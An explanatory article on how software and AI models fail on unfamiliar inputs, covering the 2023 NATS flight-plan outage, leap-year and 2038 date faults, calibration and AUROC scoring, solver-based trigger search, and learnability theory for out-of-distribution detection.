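# Predicting and repairing AI failures on unfamiliar inputs

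## What it means for a system to fail on inputs it has not met

Developers test both hand-written software and trained AI models by running them on a sample of inputs and checking the outputs. The sample is always far smaller than the range of inputs the system will receive in use, so a system can pass every test and still contain a latent fault, which is a defect that some later input will expose. The input or condition that exposes the fault is called the trigger. Research on the problem covers failure prediction and the repair of known faults. Failure prediction means estimating whether or how often a system will be wrong before anyone knows the outcome.

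A breakdown in British air traffic control shows this pattern in ordinary software. In September 2018, NATS, which provides en-route air traffic control over the United Kingdom, began using a new program to convert airlines' flight plans into a format its older systems could read. The program processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay. On 28 August 2023, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and within 20 seconds both the program and its backup had shut down. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, according to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*.

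The program had to extract the British part of the route. It worked from two lists, the airline's original plan and a longer list of waypoints that the European flight-planning system had added. It found the UK entry point in both. The exit point was missing from the original plan, which the rules allow, so the program searched that plan for the next waypoint beyond the border, and then for the one after that, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The program could not extract a valid route because the exit came before the entry, so it stopped. The backup took over, applied the same logic to the same plan, and stopped too.

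NATS had written a guide to the route logic that included a condition for this case, but the manufacturer missed it when coding. Testers then ran large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans through the program and never hit the gap, because only a plan with all six of the necessary attributes could reach it.

### Fault, trigger and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for cases like this. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input, called the activation pattern, activates it. A dormant fault is also called a latent fault, and an activation pattern is also called a trigger.

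In the NATS case, the fault was a condition that had been missing from the program for five years. The trigger was the Los Angeles plan, the error was an exit point in North Dakota, and the failure was the shutdown. These distinctions matter in practice because an investigator who stopped at the trigger would have blamed an airline for filing a plan that broke no rules.

Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on unusual combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them hard to reproduce. Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 is an example. According to Google's account, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had released new code one region at a time, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty lines ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When a policy with blank fields arrived, copies of it reached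 every region within seconds and the program crashed worldwide. The trigger can also be a date, as in leap-year and clock faults.

### Where the fault can lie

In a hand-written program the fault has an address. Someone can point to the line that is wrong or missing.

A trained model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights, so there is no faulty line of code to find. Often the fault is that the model has learned to rely on a clue that accompanied the right answer in the training data but may not accompany it elsewhere. Researchers call such a clue a spurious feature. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy example with three quantities. The first is a cause that varies with variance E², where E stands for the environment (a hospital, say). The second is Y, the quantity to predict, which equals the cause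 plus noise of variance E². The third is a clue, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1.

A model that predicts Y from the cause should multiply it by 1 in every environment, but one that predicts Y from the clue should multiply it by 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E is 1 and 0.95 when E is 3. If the second model is fitted where E is 1, it will pass any test where E is 1, but the same model's predictions will be systematically too small where E is 3.

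When a model writes code with a bug, both the program and the model may need repair. A person can find and correct the bug like any other, but doing so doesn't change whatever tendency led the model to write it, so the model may write the same bug again.

### Distributions and how they shift

A distribution is the pattern of how often different inputs occur. An input drawn from a different distribution than the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that training selects the model with the lowest average error on a sample. As the sample grows, that average approaches the model's true error, provided that the sample and the later inputs come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, this guarantee no longer holds. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts electricity demand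 from past usage and weather, and fails as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy.

In covariate shift, the distribution P(x) of inputs x changes, but P(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer for a given x, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs sitting in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right answer is still "dog". Semantic shift introduces new categories, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox. None of the available answers is right, so the best response is to decline to answer.

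Tamang and colleagues count any change in P(y|x) as semantic shift, which would include the toy example above, whereas *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reserves the term for classes that never occurred in training. The narrower sense is more useful, because a familiar input whose correct label has changed calls for a different remedy from an input of a new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, with an unknown bicycle as an example of the first and familiar objects at night as an example of the second. The two can also occur together, since a driving system could easily encounter an unknown bicycle at night.

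These definitions assume that the training distribution can be identified. For large language models that is often impossible, since developers disclose little about the training text and the text covers an enormous range. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that such models train in stages, each with its own distribution. A coding request in an odd format may be familiar from the initial training on raw text but unfamiliar from the later training on instructions. If the model then fails, it has misread the instruction, though it may well have the knowledge needed to answer.

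One way round this, described in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), is to train a model from scratch on simple stories that contain no typing errors, then add typos to a chosen share of the words. This produces a clean shift, but only in a toy model. Another way is to define OOD by results. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that some recent work labels the inputs a model gets wrong as OOD and the rest as in-distribution. Under that convention, "models fail on OOD inputs" is true by definition, so it can't help predict failures.

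### Rare inputs and inputs from outside

Wang and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability under the training distribution falls below some threshold or if it lies outside the range the distribution covers. Distinguishing these two cases is useful.

A rare input inside the distribution will turn up eventually if testers keep sampling. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a particular fault. A random test set of 1,000 inputs will miss the fault about 90% of the time, and one of 30,000 will miss it about 5% of the time. The flight plan with two DVLs was plausibly a rare input of this kind, since each of its six attributes was legitimate and only their combination was new.

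Collecting more samples from the training distribution does not help with an input from outside it. More photographs of dogs and cats will never include a fox, and the test score gives no bound on what happens when one appears. Theorems about learning state this limit precisely. A change in the proportions of familiar inputs is an intermediate case. Yu and colleagues give the example of a demographic group that is a small minority in the training data but the majority in use. Every kind of input has occurred before, but errors on that group, which barely affected the average in the original data, now largely determine it.

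Whether an input is unfamiliar is also a separate question from whether the model gets it wrong. Many models label the dog in the raincoat correctly, and many errors occur on ordinary inputs.

### Scoring a forecast of failure

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and three forecasters each state, before seeing the results, the probability that each answer is right.

| Answer | Outcome | Flat forecaster | Inflated forecaster | Graded forecaster |
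|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 40% |

The model's accuracy is 60%. The base rate of failure, meaning how often failure happens overall, is 40%.

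Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated: it said 60% ten times and six answers were right. The graded forecaster is too, with four of five right at 80% and two of five right at 40%. The inflated forecaster is badly off, since none of the four answers it rated at 90% was right. A common summary, expected calibration error, groups the forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between probability and outcome, weighted by group size. It comes to 0 for the flat and graded forecasters and 0.37 for the inflated one. (Ten forecasts suffice for arithmetic, though a real study needs far more.)

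AUROC measures how well a forecaster's probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher probability. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The inflated forecaster scores 1 because it gives every right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. The graded forecaster scores 0.71, and the flat forecaster scores 0.5. The flat forecaster is well calibrated but useless for finding the wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this combination with the same constant 60%.

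A model that ranks cases correctly can still do harm if its predicted risks are too high or too low. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes two patients with predicted risks of 7% and 1% whose observed risks were 70% and 10%. The order is right, but a doctor who trusted the predictions could send home a patient with a 70% risk.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The graded forecaster scores best at 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the flat one and 0.32 for the inflated one. Published results often include none of this information. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases and found no calibration results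 in any of them.

When failures are rare, predictions should be judged against the base rate. At NATS, a forecast of "no failure" for every flight plan would have been correct more than 15 million times and missed the one plan that caused a failure. A low base rate can also make most alarms false. Suppose one input in 1,000 causes a failure, and an alarm catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag 90 real failures and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are genuine.

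### Abstention and the test oracle

The simplest way to use a forecast is abstention, in which the system declines to answer when its chance of being right looks too low. If the model in the table withholds the five answers that the graded forecaster put at 40%, the error rate among the answers it still gives falls from 40% to 20%, but it also withholds two of its six right answers. The flat forecaster gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. The inflated forecaster would let someone withhold every wrong answer and keep every right one, but only if they knew to set the cut-off above 90%.

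Yona and colleagues calculated how many correct answers abstention discards in a more realistic case, a simulated model with good calibration, a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The published AUROCs they reviewed for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so at that level abstention makes a model safer but much less useful.

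All of these scores depend on the table's "outcome" column, which is filled in using a test oracle. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It can be a specification (a statement of what the system should do), a reference program or a person. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the usual oracles for language models, which include exact match for short questions, unit tests for code and verified final answers for mathematics. Open-ended writing has no agreed oracle, so a fluent wrong answer can pass unnoticed.

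Specifications can be faulty as well. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system may follow its specification exactly and still do something its users cannot accept, and that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences. NATS maintains that its program acted as it should when it shut down, since this kept doubtful data away from controllers, but concedes that setting aside the one bad message would have been better. Whether the shutdown counts as correct depends on whether the oracle judges it against the specification or against what users can accept.

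### Four questions

People who rely on such a system need to know four things, and the NATS case shows how far apart they are.

Predicting whether a system will fail on a particular input requires ranking inputs by how likely they are to cause a failure, and nobody at NATS had any reason to single out the Los Angeles flight plan before it arrived.

Fifteen million trouble-free plans are good evidence that the failure rate will be low, as long as the mix of plans stays the same.

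NATS's engineers could not locate the fault from the program's log, which showed that the program had stopped but not which flight plan was responsible. They could not restore the service until the manufacturer traced the plan through lower-level logs, and automatic processing was down for about six hours.

NATS changed the code within 21 days and says the change keeps the combination of six attributes from causing a shutdown. That covers the plan that failed, but another valid plan that is unusual in a different way might still stop both copies of the program. Running the Los Angeles plan again would not reveal that problem.

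## Date and boundary faults, and how to find their triggers in advance

Unlike the flight plan that stopped the NATS program, the trigger of a date fault is a date on the calendar, sometimes decades ahead, and a written rule usually determines the correct output. Date faults are therefore useful examples of how a tester can find a trigger before it causes a failure, and what the tester needs to know to find it.

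### A year from 29 February

Programs often need the date one year from now, for a renewal or expiry. In Python, a programmer might write `today.replace(year=today.year + 1)`, which adds one to the year and keeps the month and day. The line works on every day except 29 February. On 29 February 2024, it tries to create 29 February 2025, which does not exist, so Python stops with the error "day is out of range for month".

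The equivalent JavaScript rolls the date forward to 1 March and keeps running with a date that may be wrong by a day. This kind of fault is harder to notice than a crash. *DATESAT* (Cui, Tiwari and Padhye, 2026) cites research on one example, in which software at the US Patent and Trademark Office appears to have given more than 27,000 patents legally inaccurate expiry dates.

A leap-day fault caused a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2012. At 5:45 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February, when it was already 29 February in UTC, engineers noticed a problem that turned out to be crashing virtual machines as they started. The code that handled security certificates had calculated the date one year ahead by changing only the year, just like the Python line. In 2024, another leap-day fault, this time in payment machines, kept fuel pumps across New Zealand out of action for more than 10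 hours.

Another, less obvious leap-year trigger is 31 December, the 366th day. On that date in 1996, the 660 computers that controlled smelting at two aluminium plants, in New Zealand and Tasmania, shut down. On the same date in 2000, all 29 of the Norwegian railway's new Signatur trains stopped, and engineers got them moving again by setting the clocks back a month. In 2008, many of Microsoft's Zune music players froze for the day. Testing only 29 February would have missed all of these faults.

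### Clocks that run out of numbers

Many systems record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 and store it as a signed 32-bit integer. The largest value that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which corresponds to 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later the number wraps round to −2,147,483,648, and the system reads the date as 13 December 1901.

Some programs reach the 2038 limit early because they calculate future dates. The web server AOLserver had a setting to stop database requests from ever timing out, and its developers implemented "never" as one billion seconds in the future. From 01:27:28 UTC on 13 May 2006, that was past the limit, so the calculated deadlines fell in the past and the software crashed. Exactly 20 years before the limit, a contributor to a mailing list run by IANA (2018), which hosts the internet's time-zone database, warned that more such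 faults might start to appear.

An older case, DATE75, is small enough to work through by hand. The TOPS-10 operating system, which ran on DEC's PDP-10 computers, stored each date in 12 bits, using this formula:

(12 × (year − 1964) + (month − 1)) × 31 + (day − 1)

For 4 January 1975 that gives (12 × 11 + 0) × 31 + 3 = 4,095, the largest number that 12 bits can hold, so the next day's value of 4,096 did not fit. DEC's patch used three spare bits from elsewhere in the file system, which raised the maximum to 32,767 and moved the last possible date to 1 February 2052. This postponed the trigger by 77 years without removing it, and it caused trouble for programs that already used those bits for something else.

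### A rule that works for 199 years

Rethans explains in *Unix Epoch and PHP's calendar system* that Gregorian leap years are those divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A common shortcut in code checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The table compares both with a version that omits the 400-year exception.

| Year | Divides by 4 | Divides by 4 but not by 100 | Gregorian rule |
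|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | leap | common | common |
| 1996 | leap | leap | leap |
| 2000 | leap | common | leap |
| 2024 | leap | leap | leap |
| 2100 | leap | common | common |

The shortcut of treating every fourth year as a leap year agrees with the Gregorian rule from 1901 to 2099. (It gets 2000 right because years divisible by 400 are leap years. Programmers who knew the rule about centuries but not this exception got 2000 wrong.) Checking the shortcut against a perfect record of every day in those 199 years would reveal no error, and a more detailed record would not help, since both rules fit it equally well. But someone who reads the Gregorian rule can see that the shortcut omits the part about centuries and will next fail in 2100.

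However, the tester has to use the written rule that applies to the program. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year on purpose. Lotus 1-2-3 had the fault first, and Microsoft copied it into Excel so that files would stay compatible. The standard for Excel's file format later made this behavior a requirement, so a tester who checked Excel against the calendar would wrongly report a fault.

Random testing can find the Python fault, but it takes about 4,500 dates to have a 95% chance of including a leap day. A full Gregorian cycle of 400 years has 146,097 days, of which 97 are leap days, so the chance that 1,000 random dates miss all of them is (1 − 97/146,097)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 51%.

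A test of the shortcut depends far more on the range of dates than on their number. The shortcut is wrong in 3 years out of every 400. If a tester draws 1,000 random dates from the full 400-year cycle and checks the length of each date's year, there is only about a 0.05% chance that none of the dates falls in those three years. No date from 1901 to 2099 falls in a year where the shortcut is wrong, so even a million dates drawn from that range would miss the fault.

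### Deriving a trigger that nobody has seen

In boundary value analysis, the tester finds where an input's range ends, then tries the last value inside it and the first value outside. For dates, testers can find many of these limits by reading storage formats. A list of such dates that Microsoft (2005) published on a developer blog includes 13 December 1901 and 19 January 2038, the two ends of the signed 32-bit clock. It also includes 7 February 2106, where the unsigned version runs out, and 14 September 30828, the limit of a Windows file timestamp.

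The method needs only a statement of the permitted range, but it misses limits that nobody thought to list. On 1 January 2022, the malware scanner in Microsoft's Exchange mail server broke because it tried to store an update number, which began with the two-digit year, month and day, in a signed 32-bit integer. Numbers beginning with 21 fitted, but 2,201,010,001 was too large. A list like Microsoft's would not include that date, because it is not a limit of any clock. Boundary analysis also usually tests one input at a time, but the NATS fault needed six attributes together.

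Another boundary comes from how a program calculates dates. *Invalid date time created (with day "00")* (Schilder, 2020) describes how adding repeated intervals to a date in the programming language PHP produced 2770-01-00. In another thread on PHP's bug tracker, a user found that the years 2769 and 3169 triggered a fault while 2869 and 3269 did not. This is probably because PHP counts from 1970. A 400-year cycle that starts on 1 January 1970 ends on 31 December 2369, and the next two end in 2769 and 3169, so the code probably mishandled the last day of a cycle. Ten thousand random dates would miss a fault on that one day about 93% of the time, but a tester who knew how the program counted could test that day directly.

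Moving the clock forward is the most direct method. The Python library time-machine, described in *Python: time-machine 3.3.0 lets your tests time-travel even faster* (2026), replaces the current date and time inside a test, so a developer can run today's code as if it were 29 February 2028. If the fault causes a crash, the test only has to check that the program keeps running, but if it produces a wrong date, as the JavaScript does, the test also needs the correct date. The method only finds faults on dates that someone chooses to test, and changing the clock inside one program does not change the clocks of the other machines it depends on.

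In property-based testing, a tool generates inputs to look for violations of a general statement, such as "these two functions always agree", instead of running hand-picked examples. Cui and colleagues tried this on two ChatGPT-written Python functions that decide whether an event falls within 18 months of a start date. One counts the whole months that have passed, and the other calculates the end of the window and checks whether the event comes before it. Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing tool, generated 10,000 random pairs of dates and found no disagreement.

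The two functions disagree for a start date of 31 March 2025 and an event on 30 September 2026. The month-counting function counts 17 complete months, which puts the event inside the window. The end-date function adds 18 months and rounds down to 30 September because September has no 31st, which puts the event outside the window. About seven start dates a year can expose the difference, each with exactly one event date. If both dates are drawn uniformly from a span of 200 years, about one pair in four million will expose it.

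The property "the two functions always agree" is easy to specify because it doesn't require defining the right answer. For the same reason, it can't show which function is correct. That depends on what the contract or law behind the 18 months means, and two functions based on the same misreading would pass.

### Solving for the date

A tester can use an SMT solver to search for a trigger instead of guessing. The solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and tries either to find values that meet all of them or to prove that none exist. These solvers handle whole numbers well but have no built-in support for months. Cui and colleagues built DateSAT, which translates conditions about dates into conditions about whole numbers and passes them to a solver called Z3.

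For the 18-month window, the user writes down what each function computes and adds the condition that the results differ. DateSAT produced a counterexample in 0.023 seconds. CrossHair, which traced through the Python date library's own code, found none in 300 seconds on dates from 1900 to 2100.

The translation is difficult because no single way of writing a date makes it easy to add both months and days. If the solver stores the year, month and day, adding six months is easy, but adding 100 days takes 100 nested steps, each checking whether the month has ended. If it stores a running count of days, adding 100 days is a single sum, but adding six months requires first converting the count back to a calendar date. DateSAT's day count starts on 1 March 2000, so any leap day falls at the end of a counted year and doesn't shift the months before it. A hybrid version switches between the two forms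 as each operation requires.

Cui and colleagues tested five versions on 800 problems, with a limit of 20 seconds each. A language model wrote 100 of the problems to test awkward cases, a generator produced 500 at random, and 200 came from US tax law. The best single version, a hybrid, solved 93.3%. A small classifier that picked a version for each problem raised this to 94.8%. When the solver runs out of time, the user does not learn whether a counterexample exists.

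DateSAT needs a precise specification of date arithmetic, and it uses the convention of most popular libraries. It adds the years and months first, rounds down to the last day of the month if the resulting date does not exist, and then adds the days. For example, adding two years and two months to 30 December 2017 gives 30 February 2020, which is rounded down to 29 February. Adding one more day gives 1 March. A program that rolls nonexistent dates forward into the next month, like the JavaScript above, would need different rules.

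Time zones are a larger omission, because DateSAT handles only whole dates. In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 151 date and time bugs and their fixes in open-source Python projects and found that time-zone mistakes were the largest contributing factor. Most of the bugs involved building a date or time value incorrectly, often because the programmer had misunderstood a library's defaults or its behaviour in edge cases. The fixes were usually simple, changing a few lines within one function. The study covered only bugs that had already been found and fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how many similar faults remain undetected.

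### Proof, and what it rests on

A proof covers every input, and the one for the leap-year rule is short. Both the shortcut and the Gregorian rule depend only on the year's remainder after division by 400. Comparing them over any 400 consecutive years therefore shows where they differ for all years, and they differ in three of the 400. Weekdays repeat on the same cycle, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks.

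For DateSAT, Cui and colleagues used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs, to prove that each translated problem has a solution if and only if the original date problem has one. The proof assumes their rules for date arithmetic, so they tested those rules separately against existing software. They checked the validity of every date from year 1 to year 9999 against Python, along with 1.5 million sampled comparisons and sums, and compared another 3.5 million cases with Java. The proof also doesn't cover the Python code that carries out the translations, which is tested by about 3,500 unit tests instead.

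Even a proof can only be as good as its specification, and in one PHP case people could not agree on the specification. dzuczek (2019), in *date_create rolls a day back on year 0000 timestamp*, converted 20 February of the year 0 into a timestamp and back, and got 19 February. The same test worked in the year 1, and for 20 January and 20 March of the year 0. A maintainer replied that the Gregorian calendar has no year 0.

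*Weekdays are calculated incorrectly for negative years* (Fischer, 2018) had reported a related fault and met similar objections. In May 2022 another maintainer overruled those objections, explaining that PHP follows the ISO 8601 standard, which does include a year 0. The fix came the following month, three and a half years after Fischer supplied a script that reproduced the fault.

Errors in the same part of the calendar came up again in July 2026, when *Announce PHP 8.4.24* (Mann, 2026) listed a fix for timestamps in February of the year 0 that PHP misread. Cui and colleagues trace the error to timelib, PHP's date library, where equivalent conversions differed by one day. The symptom matches dzuczek's, but this could be the same fault, never fully removed, or a new one in the same place.

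Many programs will never handle the year 0, but a standard property test that converts a date to a timestamp and back would have found this fault if its generator had covered early years. Reviewers who believe that the year 0 does not exist will discard the failing case as an invalid input.

### Language models and dates

The two 18-month functions show that a model can answer one request with two plausible programs that give different results at the end of a month. Cui and colleagues also asked several models whether a company can make a certain US tax election 500 days after it first buys stock in the company it is acquiring. The deadline is the 15th day of the ninth month after the month of the "acquisition date". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both said no, reasoning that 500 days is longer than the roughly eight and a half months allowed.

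The acquisition date is the day the buyer completes a qualifying purchase, which can be up to 12 months after its first purchase. A company could buy its first shares on 12 January 2024 and reach the acquisition date on 21 December 2024. Its deadline would then be 15 September 2025, so it would still have time on 26 May 2025, 500 days after the first purchase. The mistake came more from skipping the boundary search, which means looking for the most favourable dates the law allows, than from the arithmetic.

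Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly, but they cost considerably more and took longer. Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly once it could call DateSAT, using conditions it wrote itself. One question isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests that a cheaper model can state a date problem correctly and still fail to solve it unaided.

### A trigger date known in advance

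Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. Everyone knew the trigger date, and companies and governments spent years searching their systems for these fields and repairing them. Few serious failures followed. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the repairs, because there would also have been few failures if the threat had been exaggerated.

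Because people knew the date in advance, they knew which kind of field to search for, had a deadline, and could test programs by setting the clock forward. They still didn't know which programs had the fault, and knowing the date drew their attention to that one day. The Norwegian trains, for example, ran on 1 January 2000 but stopped on 31 December that year.

Some of the repairs only postponed the problem. A program can keep its two-digit years if it assigns them to a fixed 100-year window, but it fails when the window ends. Microsoft's Schedule+ 1.0 has a window from 1920 to 2019 and does not accept later dates. In 1998, as part of the year-2000 work on the OpenVMS operating system, developers changed its C library to an unsigned 32-bit clock. This moved the 2038 limit to 2106, but the clock could no longer represent dates before 1970, which need negative numbers.

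The long-term repair for the 2038 problem is a 64-bit count of seconds, which won't overflow for about 292 billion years. Most operating systems for 64-bit hardware already use one, and Linux has supported it on 32-bit machines since 2020. But programs on those systems can still store times in 32 bits, and the change doesn't help controllers in cars or other machines that are still running in 2038 and nobody can update.

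## What training data can and cannot reveal about a new distribution

A tester can check the every-fourth-year rule against the written leap-year rule and find that it fails in 2100. A learning algorithm usually has only examples, so its conclusions about inputs unlike those examples depend on assumptions that the examples cannot confirm.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the answer for every input is 0 or 1, and let S be the set of inputs that can occur in training. Let f and g be two candidates for the true rule that give the same answer on every input in S and opposite answers on every input outside it.

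1. Every training example is an input from S with its correct answer. Because f and g agree on S, the examples would be the same whichever rule was true.
2. A learner turns examples into a model. The same examples produce the same model or, if the learner uses random numbers, the same chance of each model.
3. On an input outside S, the model's answer matches either f or g but never both. If it is wrong with probability p when f is true, it is wrong with probability 1 − p when g is true.
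4. At least one of p and 1 − p is 50% or more.

So no learner can be guaranteed to do better than chance on that input under both f and g. More examples from S don't help, because f and g agree on those too. Any guarantee outside S requires an assumption that rules out f or g.

Averaged over every possible rule, all models do equally well on unseen inputs, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For example, three unseen inputs with two possible answers each have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a model answers on an input, four of the eight sets agree with it, so every model averages 1.5 right out of 3. A learner can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and it favours the likely ones.

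The argument also limits tests of a finished system. *Learning to Test* (2026) shows that when too many of the inputs in use fall outside the range testers observed, there are two systems that behave identically within that range, but only one meets the requirement in use. A test that wrongly fails the good system 5% of the time will therefore catch the bad one at most 5% of the time.

### Assumptions that people use instead

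Theorists have studied several assumptions that could connect the training distribution to a new one:

- Covariate shift: only the frequency of inputs changes, not the right answers.
- Overlap: any input that can occur in use could also have occurred in training.
- Small divergence: any two rules the model might have learned disagree about as often on the new inputs as on the training inputs.
- Small joint error: some single rule that the model could learn does well on both distributions.

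In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues asked what a learner must assume about how the training and new distributions are related. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), small divergence and small joint error are both necessary, and together they are sufficient. Assuming covariate shift and only one of them is not enough.

Two small examples show why. Suppose a model must classify numbers as even or not, but can only learn cut-offs, such as "yes for 500 and above". It is trained on even numbers up to a million and then tested on odd ones. Covariate shift holds, and the divergence is tiny because any stretch of the number line contains about as many odd numbers as even ones. But the model learns to answer yes for every number, so it is wrong on every new input. No cut-off does well on both sets, so the joint error is large.

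In the leap-year case, the joint error is zero because the Gregorian rule is correct both before and after 2100, and covariate shift also holds. The learner still fails because that rule and the shortcut fit the examples from 1901 to 2099 equally well.

Even when the assumptions are strong enough, learning may take too much data. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones.

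### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

A system could avoid guessing on new inputs by recognising that they are unfamiliar and declining to answer. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and it is difficult because the detector trains only on familiar inputs. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that this amounts to learning a category from positive examples alone.

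In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable. They call it learnable if some algorithm approaches the best detector in a chosen class as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

One necessary condition is that being good at accepting familiar inputs must not conflict with being good at rejecting unfamiliar ones. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, R_in(h) the error rate of detector h on familiar inputs, and R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Then the condition is:

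lowest possible value of [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

This condition fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose one blurred image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and a detector can tell everything else apart. The right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. But every detector must accept or reject the blurred image, so it is wrong at least 5% of the time when α is 50%.

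The best choice also depends on α, which the training data do not reveal. If α is 10%, accepting the image leads to 1% error and rejecting it leads to 9%. If α is 90%, the error rates are reversed. Fang and colleagues prove that if any pair of distributions is allowed, including overlapping ones, OOD detection is not learnable for any nontrivial class of detectors. They reach similar results for AUROC.

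In ordinary learning, a class of rules is learnable if its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way, is finite. Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection can still fail for such a class, even when the distributions never overlap. It fails if the class can flag any single input as unfamiliar and there is no limit on how many inputs its detectors can accept.

For standard fully connected neural networks, detecting out-of-distribution inputs when the training and new distributions do not overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this result offers little practical reassurance.

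Fang and colleagues also found a condition, which they call compatibility, that is both necessary and sufficient when there are only finitely many possible training distributions over a bounded range of inputs. For each training distribution, one detector must be nearly the best at both tasks, whichever permitted unfamiliar distribution it faces. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there must be a single detector h that satisfies R_in(h) ≤ lowest R_in + ε and R_out(h) ≤ lowest R_out + ε for all of those unfamiliar distributions.

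This helps explain why some benchmarks are easier than others. Photographs of animals and vehicles are far from handwritten digits, and Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when there is a gap between the two sets. But two sets of animal and vehicle photographs with slightly different categories may overlap, and detection may then be impossible to learn.

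### With and without a known sample size

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that these results are so pessimistic partly because they use a strict definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a number of samples, known before seeing any data, that is enough for every permitted pair of distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm keeps drawing samples until it has enough, and it is certain to stop eventually, but nobody can say in advance when.

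Even under the weaker definition, no detector is guaranteed to work if the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap. Any finite sample of familiar inputs leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them. A detector that rejects everything in the gaps will reject many familiar inputs, while one that accepts inputs there may accept unfamiliar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If α is 10%, this bound is 9%, compared with the 10% error from accepting every input without any training. Their proof uses a class with a VC dimension of 1, so it disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

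Further assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable if the sample size is not known in advance? | Learnable if it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
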